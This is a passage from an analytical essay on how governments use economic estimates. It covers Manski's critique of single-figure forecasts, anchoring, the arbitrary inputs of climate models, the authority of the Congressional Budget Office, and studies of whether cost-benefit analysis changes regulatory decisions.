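Even an official who faces no critics and only wants to make a good decision can go wrong by relying on a single figure. The figure may look more certain than it is and draw attention away from harms that nobody has given a dollar value. Some people who hold this view would keep economic risk models but change how analysts report the results, while others would stop putting prices on lives and nature.

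### Six kinds of unwarranted certainty

The economist Charles Manski calls the problem "incredible certitude", using "incredible" in its literal sense of hard to believe. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2011) starts from the fact that conclusions depend on assumptions as well as data. With the same data, stronger assumptions give a more precise but less believable answer. An analyst can therefore always produce a single figure by assuming enough. Manski lists six practices that create false certainty.

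| Practice | What happens | One of Manski's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People accept a prediction as true by convention | In 2010 CBO estimated that health care reform would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and the press largely repeated this as fact |
| Dueling certitudes | Analysts with different assumptions publish contradictory figures, each without a range | A former CBO director replied that the reform would raise deficits by $562 billion |
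| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen in advance | Milton Friedman argued for school vouchers without citing evidence on how they affect education |
| Wishful extrapolation | Analysts assume without good reason that a finding holds elsewhere | US regulators approve heart drugs after short trials that may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks |
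| Illogical certitude | Someone draws a conclusion that does not follow | Some researchers infer from the heritability of IQ that social policy can do little, although eyeglasses help people with inherited poor eyesight |
| Media overreach | Journalists present a new finding as settled | A front-page article valued an excellent kindergarten teacher at $320,000 a year when the public could see only the study's slides |

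Officials used dueling certitudes in a dispute over cocaine policy in the 1990s. RAND, a research organization, estimated that cutting American cocaine consumption by 1 percent would take an extra $34 million if spent on treating users, or $783 million if spent on controlling supply in the producing countries. The Institute for Defense Analyses, another research organization, put the cost of intercepting cocaine near its source at only a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The White House's drug policy director cited the RAND study to Congress in support of treatment, and the chairman of a House subcommittee cited the Institute's study in support of interception. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski found neither study a persuasive basis for policy. Plausible changes to RAND's assumptions could reverse its main conclusion, and the Institute's study had attributed every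 departure of cocaine prices from a smooth decline to interception.

Manski prefers to show readers how the answer changes with the assumptions. He and the criminologist Daniel Nagin did this for young offenders in Utah, asking whether confinement makes them more likely to reoffend than treatment outside an institution. Without any assumption about how judges choose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges choose whichever sentence minimizes reoffending, the data suggest that confining everyone would increase crime, but if judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the data suggest that it would reduce crime. An official who reads all three results learns that the answer depends on how judges choose sentences, which researchers could investigate.

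### Why officials get one number

According to a story that Manski says may be apocryphal, an economist once gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Many economists who advise governments believe that officials cannot cope with anything but a single number. Analysts also have their own reasons to give one, since other researchers and the public reward strong findings. In 1963, the economist Oskar Morgenstern suggested that statistical agencies may also fear that Congress will cut their funding if they admit to doubts.

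Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, found little support for the idea that people need certainty. Only about 3 to 7 percent of people ever develop the anxiety disorder that psychologists associate with an inability to tolerate uncertainty. People surveyed about their own futures commonly express doubt.

A single figure makes decisions simpler, but officials who treat it as certain have no reason to look for better evidence. A ministry that takes an estimated 1 percent chance of its dam collapsing as fact will see no point in paying for another survey, even though the survey might raise the estimate enough to make rebuilding the better choice.

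Some experimental evidence also suggests that readers accept ranges. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) showed participants mock intelligence reports that gave the probability of an event as a range or as a single figure. Looking back on a forecast, participants tended to blame its source less and find it more credible if it had given a range. But in one of the three studies, participants considered a range more useful when the probability was higher and a single figure more useful when it was lower. Catastrophe models usually deal with low probabilities, so their readers may be especially likely to want a single figure.

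Manski proposes that CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, and keep a single figure only where the budget process requires one. In the 2018 paper he suggests the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes, or a fan chart like those the Bank of England has published for inflation since 1996. British departments already had to give a central estimate with upper and lower bounds when they assessed the costs and benefits of legislation. Manski hopes that Congress would make better decisions with ranges, but acknowledges that it might not, because its members bargain with one another and better information can sometimes lead bargainers to a worse result.

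### Anchoring

A published figure might influence even an official who knows it is unreliable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually by too little, an effect they called anchoring. In one experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

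People also anchor on figures they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Students who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median estimate of 512. Those who saw them in descending order began with larger products and gave a median estimate of 2,250.

Anchoring may make ranges too narrow as well. In studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave low and high values that should have contained the truth 98 percent of the time, but the truth fell outside them about 30 percent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman thought people started from their best estimate and did not move far enough from it in either direction. If budget analysts do the same, the low and high scores that Manski wants will often be too close together.

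The people in these experiments made estimates alone and did not negotiate, so the claim that a central estimate would act as an anchor when officials bargain is an inference. Suppose an agency and the White House disagree about how strict a rule should be, and a study values the harm at $50 a ton, with a plausible range from $10 to $200. If both sides start from $50 and adjust too little, they will settle on a rule that fits $50 better than the evidence justifies. This is plausible, but negotiators have their own goals and often have rival estimates. A central estimate also usually contains some information, unlike a number from a wheel, so officials who stay close to it may be learning from it. The evidence for anchoring would be stronger if officials stayed close to a figure that they knew contained almost no information.

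### Precise results from arbitrary inputs

Governments estimate the social cost of carbon using integrated assessment models, which combine climate science with economics. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argues in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that modelers can get almost any result they like, because neither theory nor data settles the most important inputs. William Nordhaus's 2008 work implied a cost of about $20 or less per ton of carbon dioxide, while Nicholas Stern's 2007 work implied more than $200.

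The discount rate explains much of this difference. Economists often calculate it as δ + ηg, where δ is the rate at which they reduce the value of future welfare only because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, which gives 5.5 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Stern set δ near zero and η at 1, which gives about 2 percent. A loss of $1,000 a century from now is worth less than $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $138 at Stern's. The choice of δ is partly ethical, and Pindyck thinks economists have little to say about it beyond their personal views.

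Pindyck considers the damage function, which converts warming into lost output, even less well founded. In Nordhaus's model, warming of T degrees reduces output to 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²) of what it would otherwise be, and no theory or data shows that T² is better than T³. If π₁ is zero and π₂ is set in each version to give a 2 percent loss at 2 degrees, the loss at 6 degrees is 16 percent with T² and 36 percent with T³.

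Some modelers respond by running Monte Carlo simulations, but Pindyck argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) that they would have to invent the probability distributions for the inputs too. The resulting range would describe the modeler's guesses, so publishing such a range, as Manski recommends, could create another kind of false certainty. Pindyck prefers a simple analysis that shows how the result changes with a few key inputs (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, 2018).

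Pindyck's main concern about officials is that they may trust complicated models because of their "veneer of scientific legitimacy". He gives the example of 1970s models that predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. He thinks these models ignored basic economics, but that people trusted them partly because they required a computer. He would rely on expert opinion instead, perhaps with simple models that readers can follow. Defenders of the larger models answer that experts have models in their heads, and that an explicit model is easier to check. This is a good argument for publishing the equations, but an official who sees only the final figure cannot check the model.

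### What a price leaves out

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman object to the prices themselves. Their *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) calls cost-benefit analysis a "deeply flawed method" that repeatedly gives biased results. They regard protecting health and nature as a moral matter, and think a government that prices lives in effect creates a market in them without the consent of the people at risk. In *Priceless Benefits, Costly Mistakes* (2004), Ackerman shares Pindyck's worry about false scientific authority and accuses the Bush administration of using economics in this way to weaken protections.

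Critics also argue that pricing some effects devalues the others, because an effect without a price adds nothing to the total. In EPA's analysis of lead in gasoline, savings on car maintenance made up nearly half of the priced benefits, while preventing lasting damage to children's brains added nothing. Someone who read only the totals could think the rule was largely about car maintenance. The priced benefits were large enough to justify that rule anyway, but when a rule's priced benefits are smaller than its costs, leaving out the other effects could change the decision. The 1993 executive order directs agencies to consider effects that they cannot quantify, so the strength of this objection depends on whether officials do so.

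### Choosing with a range

Officials deciding about a risk usually have to choose an action, and they can do so without settling on one estimate. A common reply to Manski is that a decision needs one number, and he accepts this for accounting and for tasks such as dividing seats in Congress among the states, which requires a single population figure for each. For decisions about risk, officials can instead use a rule called minimax regret. For each option, they work out the most it could cost beyond the best available one, then choose the option for which that amount is smallest. The table applies this rule to the dam, using the two ends of the engineers' range for the chance of collapse.

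| Average cost, $ million | If the chance is 0.2% | If the chance is 6% | Most the ministry could regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 65 | 645 | 345 |
| Inspect | 40 | 330 | 30 |
| Rebuild | 300 | 300 | 260 |

The ministry inspects the dam under this rule but would rebuild it under maximin, a more cautious rule based only on the worst column. Manski concedes that decision theory cannot establish which rule is right, so officials who are given a range must still judge how cautious to be.

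A more serious reply is that readers given a range will choose whichever end they like. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) showed in *At Home on the Range* that people interpret ranges in widely different ways. According to the European food safety guide *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, many participants who saw only the two ends thought all values between them were equally likely, a similar share thought the middle was more likely, and a few thought the extremes were.

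Political beliefs affect these interpretations. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) examined how people read a range for future global warming. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people who more readily accepted climate change tended to see the middle or higher values as more likely, while more skeptical people tended to see all values as equally likely or the lower ones as more likely. Skill with numbers did not explain the difference. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, for instance with a graph.

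These results count most against publishing only a low and a high score, which was Manski's simplest proposal. A fan chart, or a range with a best estimate inside it, leaves less room for wishful reading. But a best estimate again gives readers a number to anchor on, so a government may have to accept some anchoring to reduce wishful reading. The participants were not officials, but other researchers have directly tested how officials read ranges.

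Single figures do not prevent selective reading either, since the officials in the cocaine dispute chose different studies. Frank admissions of doubt can also be read selectively. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, welcomed Pindyck's attack on climate models as support for its own conclusions. Yet Pindyck thinks governments should push hard to reduce emissions, according to an Independent Institute review of his later book.

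### The headline number of a new model

If this view is right, officials will quote a new model's headline number much more often than its range. A change in the central estimate will affect their decisions, while a wider range around the same estimate will have little effect. Negotiators will settle near the published figure even when they know the evidence for it is weak. Officials will also pay less attention to unpriced harms once they have a monetary total.

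All of these problems could be severe for AI catastrophe models. Pindyck says we can learn nothing from climate models about the likelihood of a climate catastrophe, and AI modelers have no past AI catastrophe to learn from. Charles Jones's case for spending $100 billion a year on AI safety rests on what people alive today would pay to reduce their own risk of death. A government that adopted this figure might overlook what the figure leaves out, such as the loss of future generations.

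The view would be much weaker if officials who received the same central estimate made different choices depending on how wide its range was.

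## The view that a number is as strong as the body behind it: the Congressional Budget Office

Most officials cannot check an economic estimate themselves, whether it is a single figure or a range. A fourth view is that they accept a number because they accept the office that produced it and the rules it followed. The main evidence is a history of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) by Philip Joyce, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland who worked at CBO in the early 1990s. Joyce writes about only one agency, so applying his history to other models is an inference.

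### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

Before 1974, almost all credible estimates of what federal policies would cost came from the president's budget office. President Nixon also refused to spend money that Congress had approved for programs he opposed. As Joyce (2024) recounts in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, Congress responded with a law that restricted such refusals and created CBO, so that members could challenge the president's figures. Nixon signed it in July 1974.

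Robert Reischauer, who later directed CBO, compared the House's idea for the office to a manhole. Congress would drop in a bill, and twenty minutes later somebody would hand up a piece of paper with the cost. The Senate also wanted detailed policy analysis, and its candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, became the first director in 1975. Under Rivlin, CBO decided never to recommend a policy.

Republicans were suspicious of CBO at first, because Rivlin had worked for Democratic administrations and at the Brookings Institution, which many of them considered left of center. They began to change their minds when CBO criticized the energy plan of President Carter, a Democrat. CBO later challenged the optimistic forecasts that allowed President Reagan to promise tax cuts, more defense spending and a balanced budget all at once. Rivlin's successor, the Republican Rudy Penner, kept her staff and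 practices, and later directors from both parties continued those practices.

Joyce thinks disputes with presidents did much to build CBO's reputation. In 1994 the Clinton administration said its health plan would reduce the deficit over ten years. CBO estimated that the plan would increase the deficit, and this estimate contributed to the plan's defeat. CBO also influenced figures it did not produce. Former career staff at OMB said they used the prospect of a rival CBO estimate to persuade political appointees to moderate their claims.

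The self-interest of members of Congress also helped protect the office. Joyce summarizes Rocco's explanation that the Budget Committees in both chambers defend CBO because it makes them more powerful. Other members have found it more useful to ask CBO questions whose answers favor their bills than to abolish it.

### How CBO makes a score

CBO starts from a baseline, its projection of federal spending, revenue and deficits over the next ten years if current laws generally stay in place. Analysts then estimate how a bill would change those amounts. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that a conventional estimate includes changes in people's behavior, such as how many more would claim a benefit, but holds the size of the economy fixed. A "dynamic" estimate, which Congress can request, also includes the bill's effects on the economy. For changes to the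 tax code, CBO must by law use estimates from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional body.

CBO uses fixed conventions to settle many questions it would otherwise have to judge case by case. For example, if the administration has formally proposed a regulation but not yet issued it, CBO typically includes 50 percent of the budgetary effect in its baseline, according to its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). The true chance must vary from one regulation to another, but the convention means CBO doesn't have to predict what each administration will do.

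A score is normally a single amount, which CBO (2025) says generally reflects the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes. *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* (Joyce, 2021) defends this practice against proposals for ranges, such as Manski's. Congress enforces its budget rules by comparing a bill's cost with a limit, and it is hard to see how it could do so if the cost were "somewhere between X and Y". Joyce also expects a bill's supporters to quote the low end as the cost and its opponents to quote the high end.

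### How scores change bills

CBO influences legislation most consistently before anyone outside Congress sees a score. Committee staff send drafts to CBO, receive preliminary estimates, and often change a bill that would cost more than they intended. Published scores therefore often match a bill's stated target exactly. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age*, a summary of an earlier paper by Joyce, calls this a welcome result of the exchange. The exchange also makes CBO's influence hard to measure, because the drafts that failed usually stay private.

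The health reform of 2009 and 2010 is the clearest case. President Obama promised not to sign a bill that added to the deficit, and said the plan would cost about $900 billion over ten years. A former Senate staff member told Joyce that the deficit pledge "handed CBO the keys". CBO had explained in December 2008 how it would treat the main elements of a reform, so the drafters could often predict a score. The coverage provisions in the bill the Senate passed in December 2009 came to $871 billion. In its last estimate before the final vote in March 2010, CBO put them at $938 billion and estimated that the whole package would reduce deficits by $143 billion.

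Part of that saving came from the ten-year window. The package included an insurance program for long-term care that would collect premiums for five years before it paid any benefits, and CBO counted the program as saving about $70 billion. The administration gave up on the program in 2011 because it could not find a way to make it financially sustainable. Obama's target had pushed the drafters to find real savings, but it also gave them a reason to include a program whose main costs fell outside the window.

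In 2017, Republicans tried to repeal much of the same law, and CBO's estimate of how many more people would be uninsured became better known than its budget estimates. In March, CBO estimated that the House bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years and leave 24 million more people without health insurance in 2026. House leaders withdrew the bill that month. In May, the House passed an amended version before CBO had scored it. CBO later estimated that this version would increase the number of uninsured people by 23 million, and the Senate's version by 22 million. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, cited CBO's analysis when she announced her opposition, and in July the Senate rejected a narrower repeal bill by 51 votes to 49. Governors, doctors and patients were also campaigning against repeal, so nobody can say how many votes the estimates changed.

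In November 2021, five House Democrats delayed the vote on President Biden's Build Back Better bill by about two weeks because they wanted fiscal information from CBO first. They hoped to confirm the White House's figures, which showed the bill paying for itself. CBO estimated that the bill would add $367 billion to deficits over ten years, or $160 billion after counting $207 billion in revenue from stricter tax enforcement. The White House expected about $400 billion from enforcement, enough to cover the full $367 billion. Although CBO's score was worse than they had been told to expect, all five Democrats accepted the White House's enforcement figure and voted for the bill the next day.

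CBO's estimates hurt the bill more in the Senate. At Republicans' request, CBO calculated in December that the bill would add about $3 trillion to deficits if Congress made its temporary programs permanent. Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat whose vote the bill needed, cited CBO on the bill's long-run cost when he rejected it.

Scores seem to constrain a bill most when a politician has publicly promised to meet a target. Joyce finds that CBO has had less influence over the total budget in periods when Congress was less interested in reducing deficits, including most of the past two decades. An institution can therefore keep its reputation but lose influence because officials stop caring about the quantity it measures.

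### What the accuracy record covers

CBO compares its baseline projections with actual results every year. For projections made several months before a fiscal year begins, CBO (2026) reports an average error, in either direction, of about 6 percent for revenue and 3 percent for spending. The average error for the deficit is 1.1 percent of GDP. Revenue in 2025 was $334 billion higher than CBO had projected in June 2024, an error of 6 percent. More than a third of the difference came from customs duties, mainly because the administration raised tariffs, and CBO's rules prevent it from predicting such changes.

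The errors are much larger in some years. In May 2022, CBO underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9 percent of GDP. But the errors have not consistently been in the same direction. In an older review, CBO found that it had overestimated the next year's deficit by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP and underestimated the sixth year's by an average of 0.1 percent.

This record is weak evidence of how accurate scores are. CBO points out that most bills it scores never become law. The effect of an enacted bill is often a small part of a large program, and nobody can observe what the program would have cost without the bill. A score is also the difference between two projections, so some errors in the baseline cancel out. Unexpected inflation, for example, raises revenue both with the bill and without it.

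The missing record is good evidence for the institutional view. Members of Congress who trust a score usually cannot have proof that earlier scores were right, so they must be relying on something else, such as CBO's neutrality, its consistent methods, or the lack of another figure that both parties will accept.

CBO does publish information about uncertainty in its estimates. Its cost estimates now list the main areas of uncertainty on the first page. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, welcomed this change. CBO's technical papers sometimes give ranges for important inputs. To model how the 2025 tax and spending law would affect the economy, CBO (2026) used a central estimate that each extra dollar of demand raises output by $1.15 over a year, with a low estimate of $0.38 and a high one of $1.90. A member of Congress who reads only the cost of a bill will not see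 this fivefold range.

### The 2025 tax and spending law

The law CBO was modeling there was also the hardest recent test of its authority. On May 22, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act by 215 votes to 214 without a full score of the final text, as The Fiscal Times reported in *Republican Tax Bill Would Add $2.4 Trillion to the Deficit, CBO Says* (2025). In early June CBO estimated that the bill would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. In CBO's breakdown, which Claremont McKenna College reproduces, revenue falls by $3.7 trillion and non-interest spending falls by $1.3 trillion.

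Republican leaders began attacking CBO before the estimate came out. According to the Associated Press (2025), the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called CBO "historically wrong". The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was "flat wrong" because it had underestimated revenue after the 2017 tax cuts. Revenue was $1.5 trillion, or 5.6 percent, higher than CBO had predicted, but CBO attributed much of the difference to the burst of inflation that began in 2021. Inflation would have raised revenue without any tax cut, so the error is poor evidence that CBO overstates what tax cuts cost. Thune was also partly blaming the wrong office, because the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate the effects of tax changes.

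Counting this bill's economic effects raised its estimated ten-year cost to $2.8 trillion (Fortune, 2025), even though supporters of tax cuts often argue that a conventional score ignores the growth a cut will cause. Fortune reported that the estimate rose because the bill would push up interest rates and add $441 billion to the interest on debt that the government already expected to have.

Other critics have a better case. OpenTheBooks, a group that audits government spending, concludes in *Scoring the Score Keepers* that CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable but that its scores of the largest laws have been far off. For example, CBO first expected the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 to save $238 billion, but the law now appears likely to cost about $300 billion. The National Taxpayers Union supports a bill that would require CBO to compare the actual effects of major laws with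 its original estimates. Such reviews would help most with new programs, because their costs are easier to isolate.

Some of the alleged errors come from comparing different things. The Daily Caller News Foundation described an estimate for the 2010 health reform that "ballooned" by 123 percent in two years, to $1.76 trillion. The earlier estimate ended in 2019 and included only six years of the main benefits, while the later one ran to 2022.

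Critics also complain that outsiders cannot inspect CBO's models. At a hearing in November 2025, members questioned its director, Phillip Swagel, about modeling, transparency and the case for an independent audit, according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025). In February 2026 CBO released the computer code for ten models, including those for tariffs, the Social Security trust funds and delays in repairing Navy ships (CBO 2026). The release did not include its health insurance simulation model, which has produced some of its most disputed estimates. Joyce suspects that some people who demand transparency mainly dislike the results, and he doubts that CBO can ever satisfy them. He may be right about their motives, but CBO still has good reason to publish its code, because it asks people to trust its work.

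### Who chooses the baseline

The most important dispute of 2025 was over which baseline to use when estimating the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts. Republicans had set many of the cuts to expire at the end of 2025, partly because a Senate rule restricts bills that raise deficits after the period they cover. Under a current-law baseline, taxes would rise in 2026, so preventing the rise would cost trillions of dollars. Under a current-policy baseline, the cuts are assumed to continue, so extending them would cost nothing.

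CBO scored the Senate's version against two baselines. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) explains that the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had adjusted one of them to reflect current tax policy. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports the results for the whole bill.

| Version of the bill | Method | Change in deficits over ten years |
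|---|---|---|
| House | Current law | $2.4 trillion increase |
| House | Current law, with economic effects | $2.8 trillion increase |
| Senate | Current law | Nearly $3.3 trillion increase |
| Senate | Current policy | $508 billion decrease |
| Enacted law | Current law | $3.4 trillion increase |

The choice of baseline changed the Senate bill's score by about $3.8 trillion, more than the score itself. Republicans could fairly say that CBO's usual baseline does not strictly follow current law either. Congress requires CBO to assume that most large spending programs will continue after they expire, and that Social Security will pay full benefits even when its trust fund runs out. These and similar assumptions added $3.1 trillion to the ten-year deficits CBO projected in January 2025. A member could reasonably ask why the baseline automatically extends food assistance but not a tax cut.

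The objection to the current-policy baseline is that it lets Congress avoid ever counting most of a tax cut's cost. Congress could pass a cut for one year, record one year's cost, and then make it permanent at no recorded cost. This seems to be a decisive argument against using one baseline for the original law and another for its extension, as the Senate did. It does not show that current law would be the better baseline if Congress used the same one every time.

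The bill became law on July 4. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) measured it against the usual January baseline, and the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, gives the result as $3.4 trillion.

The simplest version of the institutional view fails this test. CBO had the same standing and methods as before, but the leaders of the majority dismissed its estimate and passed a more expensive bill. House committees still used CBO's estimates to show that they had met the savings targets in the House's budget plan. The Senate's leaders could have relied on the White House's economists, but they also wanted a favorable figure from CBO, calculated on a baseline they chose.

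CBO therefore has authority both because some members believe its estimates and because the budget process needs an official number whether members believe it or not. In 2025, Republican leaders rejected the estimate as a prediction but kept using CBO's numbers in the budget process. CBO's scores are advisory and the Budget Committees enforce the rules, so the majority could change the most important assumption without changing anything at CBO. Porter's theory that officials use numbers to defend decisions explains this part of the episode better than trust in CBO does.

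### Disasters that never reach the budget

A CBO score covers only the federal budget and, as the American Action Forum's *CBO Scoring of Preventive Health Measures* notes, does not judge a policy's value to society. When CBO analyzes a new medical treatment, it adds up the government's share of the cost, any savings from better health, and the effect of longer lives on taxes and benefits. Saving lives can therefore worsen a treatment's score, because people who live longer may collect more from Medicare.

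Joyce agrees that Congress should consider a bill's benefits but does not want CBO to estimate them, because they are much harder than costs to express in dollars and because an office that published the net benefits of every bill would come close to recommending policies. On this argument, CBO's neutrality depends partly on leaving out much of what matters about a bill. That is reasonable only if members get information about benefits elsewhere and give it similar weight.

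Measures to prevent disasters score especially badly. In the example of the old dam, rebuilding would save society an average of $145 million over ten years. If the federal government normally paid a fifth of flood losses, it would save an average of $29 million, while rebuilding would cost $300 million. CBO might not count even the $29 million, because Congress usually pays for disaster relief through separate laws. The score would also normally exclude any protection after the tenth year, although a new dam might last a century.

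CBO can score a bill about rare events when it has enough past cases. A 2023 rail safety bill would have created a fund to reimburse communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials. CBO used Transportation Department records to estimate about 80 such spills a year at an average cost of $230,000, or roughly $18 million a year. It expected most spills to cost less than the average and the worst to cost several times more. With 80 spills a year, the average is a good guide to what the fund would spend.

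No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, and the scoring rules would leave out most of the benefit of preventing one. If Congress paid for inspections of advanced AI systems, CBO would count the inspectors' salaries as a cost. A conventional score holds the size of the economy fixed, so it would not reflect a lower chance of economic collapse. A dynamic estimate could in principle include that change, but CBO would first need an estimate of the probability, and the score would still omit the value of the lives saved.

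CBO already makes an assumption about how AI will affect productivity, but no office with comparable standing publishes estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. If authority comes mainly from institutions, officials will treat figures like Charles Jones's as one economist's opinion, however good the model is, until a body they already rely on adopts them. Adoption could then do more than any improvement in the evidence to make officials accept the figures. Events in 2025 suggest that even an adopted figure would constrain officials only as long as the people who control the rules wanted it to.

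## Do the numbers change what governments decide?

The lead rule and the health reform scores are well known because economic estimates seem to have mattered in both cases, so they cannot show how often estimates matter. Researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of decisions and checked whether governments tend to choose options with better numbers. They have found little sign of this in American regulation. In Scandinavian transport planning, politicians mostly do not favor projects with good numbers, though Swedish civil servants do. A randomized experiment in Brazil found that mayors probably do act on research, at least when the policy is cheap.

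### Why the question is hard

Researchers usually cannot see the options that officials considered and dropped. An agency publishes an analysis for a rule it wants to issue, and a transport ministry analyzes projects that have passed an early screening. This selection problem can hide a large effect of the numbers on what officials decide.

Suppose a ministry's engineers suggest 60 dam projects, of which 30 would cost more than they are worth. The staff know that the finance ministry will ask for cost-benefit ratios, so they quietly drop 25 of the bad projects. The minister then chooses among the remaining 35 to please marginal districts, without looking at the ratios. A researcher who studies those 35 will find no link between the ratios and the choices, even though the analysis kept 25 bad projects off the list.

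The selection problem can also make the numbers appear to influence decisions when they do not. If analysts choose their assumptions to suit a decision already made, the chosen options will have good numbers.

Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, suggest that deterring bad proposals could be the most important function of economic analysis, and note that most statistical studies would miss it. One of them helped draft the White House version of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Early drafts would have required controls on toxic emissions that were impossible or extremely expensive for what they achieved. The final law was milder, partly because of the economic analysis, but someone who read only that law would not know this.

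### American regulation

Hahn and Tetlock reviewed the research on American rules and found little evidence that analysis had a large overall effect, though they could not rule one out. The most direct test in their review is Farrow's study of 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rules that the government rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the rules it adopted. If officials had chosen by cost per life saved, the rejected rules should have been much more expensive.

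Hahn and Tetlock also examined 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had monetized a substantial part of the benefits and costs. For 14 rules, the costs probably exceeded the benefits, by a total of $2.8 billion a year. The other 81 passed, but this is weak evidence that the estimates influenced decisions, because agencies wrote the estimates, and an agency defending a decision would also produce estimates that favor it. The 14 failures are stronger evidence, because they show that agencies sometimes went ahead despite their own numbers, perhaps because a law required the rule or because it had benefits that nobody had given a dollar value.

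The people who do the analysis think it has more influence. When Morgenstern asked economists about 12 environmental rules they had worked on, they reported that analysis had lowered the cost of all 12 and raised the benefits of five. They were judging their own work, but their claims were fairly modest. They said analysis helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but seldom led the agency to consider a completely different solution. A study that records only whether the agency issued a rule will miss changes to those details.

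Analysis could pay for itself even if it changes too few decisions for a statistical study to detect. Hahn and Tetlock estimate that analyzing and reviewing a major rule costs about $720,000, or roughly $72 million a year for 100 rules. They estimate that stopping the 14 rules that failed would have saved more than $250 million a year. That figure is probably much too low, because it spreads the $2.8 billion over the 11 years in which agencies issued the rules and so counts only one year of each rule's excess cost.

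Another approach is to check whether agencies explain how an analysis affected their decisions. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) reports the results of the Mercatus Center's Regulatory Report Card, for which pairs of trained readers scored 130 major rules proposed between 2008 and 2013. For 29 rules (22 percent), the agency explained reasonably thoroughly how the analysis had affected a major decision. For 77 (59 percent), it gave no explanation or mentioned the analysis without saying how it had mattered. For 71 of the 130 rules, the agency neither showed that it had chosen the option with the highest net benefits nor explained why it preferred another.

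The scores measure what agencies claimed, which may differ from what they did. Even so, agencies' silence about using the analyses fits poorly with two of the four views. Officials who base decisions on the numbers would normally say so, and officials who use numbers to defend a decision should be even more eager to cite them. Ellig offers a possible explanation. Opponents can attack an analysis in court if the agency relied on it, so an agency may keep quiet about an analysis it used.

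Carrigan and colleagues tested whether this caution makes sense. Of 126 rules from the same period that agencies later finalized, courts struck down at least part of 23. When the agency had not explained how it used its analysis, the quality of the analysis made no detectable difference. When it had, each extra point on a 20-point quality scale was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance of losing in court. Agencies that explained how they used a very poor analysis, scoring 5 or less, were more likely to lose than those that gave no explanation.

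This result is fragile because the researchers had only 23 losses and more than 20 control variables, but it supports the view that agencies write for hostile readers. Agencies also explained themselves more often when their analysis was better, with an average score of 11.7 compared with 10.0 for the rest.

The law behind a rule matters too. *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Bull and Ellig, 2018) found that agencies wrote better analyses, and explained more fully how they used them, when Congress had named the economic factors they must consider. In 33 appeals court opinions, judges also examined the economics more closely when the law was specific. According to research that Carrigan and colleagues cite, the Consumer Product Safety Commission stopped doing cost-benefit analysis when Congress relaxed the requirement to do it, because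 the commission expected to issue rules faster without it. These findings favor the institutional view, although they concern the authority of a legal requirement more than the reputation of the office that produces the number.

Political attention may reduce the influence of economics. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall, two former OIRA employees who support cost-benefit analysis, described their study of 109 rules in The Regulatory Review. They were disappointed to find that rules with more extensive analyses did not have higher net benefits. Rules that attracted little attention tended to have higher net benefits. Of 25 rules that drew few public comments and were not issued in an administration's last six months, 17 had net benefits above the median. Of 44 rules that drew many comments or were issued in those last months, 30 were below the median.

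Officials may follow the economics unless a rule draws wide attention, and then respond to pressure. But controversial rules may also be harder to write well, or may attract comments because they are expensive. Shapiro and Morrall also found that rules with small positive net benefits, between zero and $100 million, had less thorough analyses than other rules, which supports the defensive view. They suspect that some agencies felt pressure to show a positive total and cut corners to get one.

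### Roads and railways

Transport plans are a better test than regulation because a government chooses among many similar projects at once, and researchers can often see which ones it rejected.

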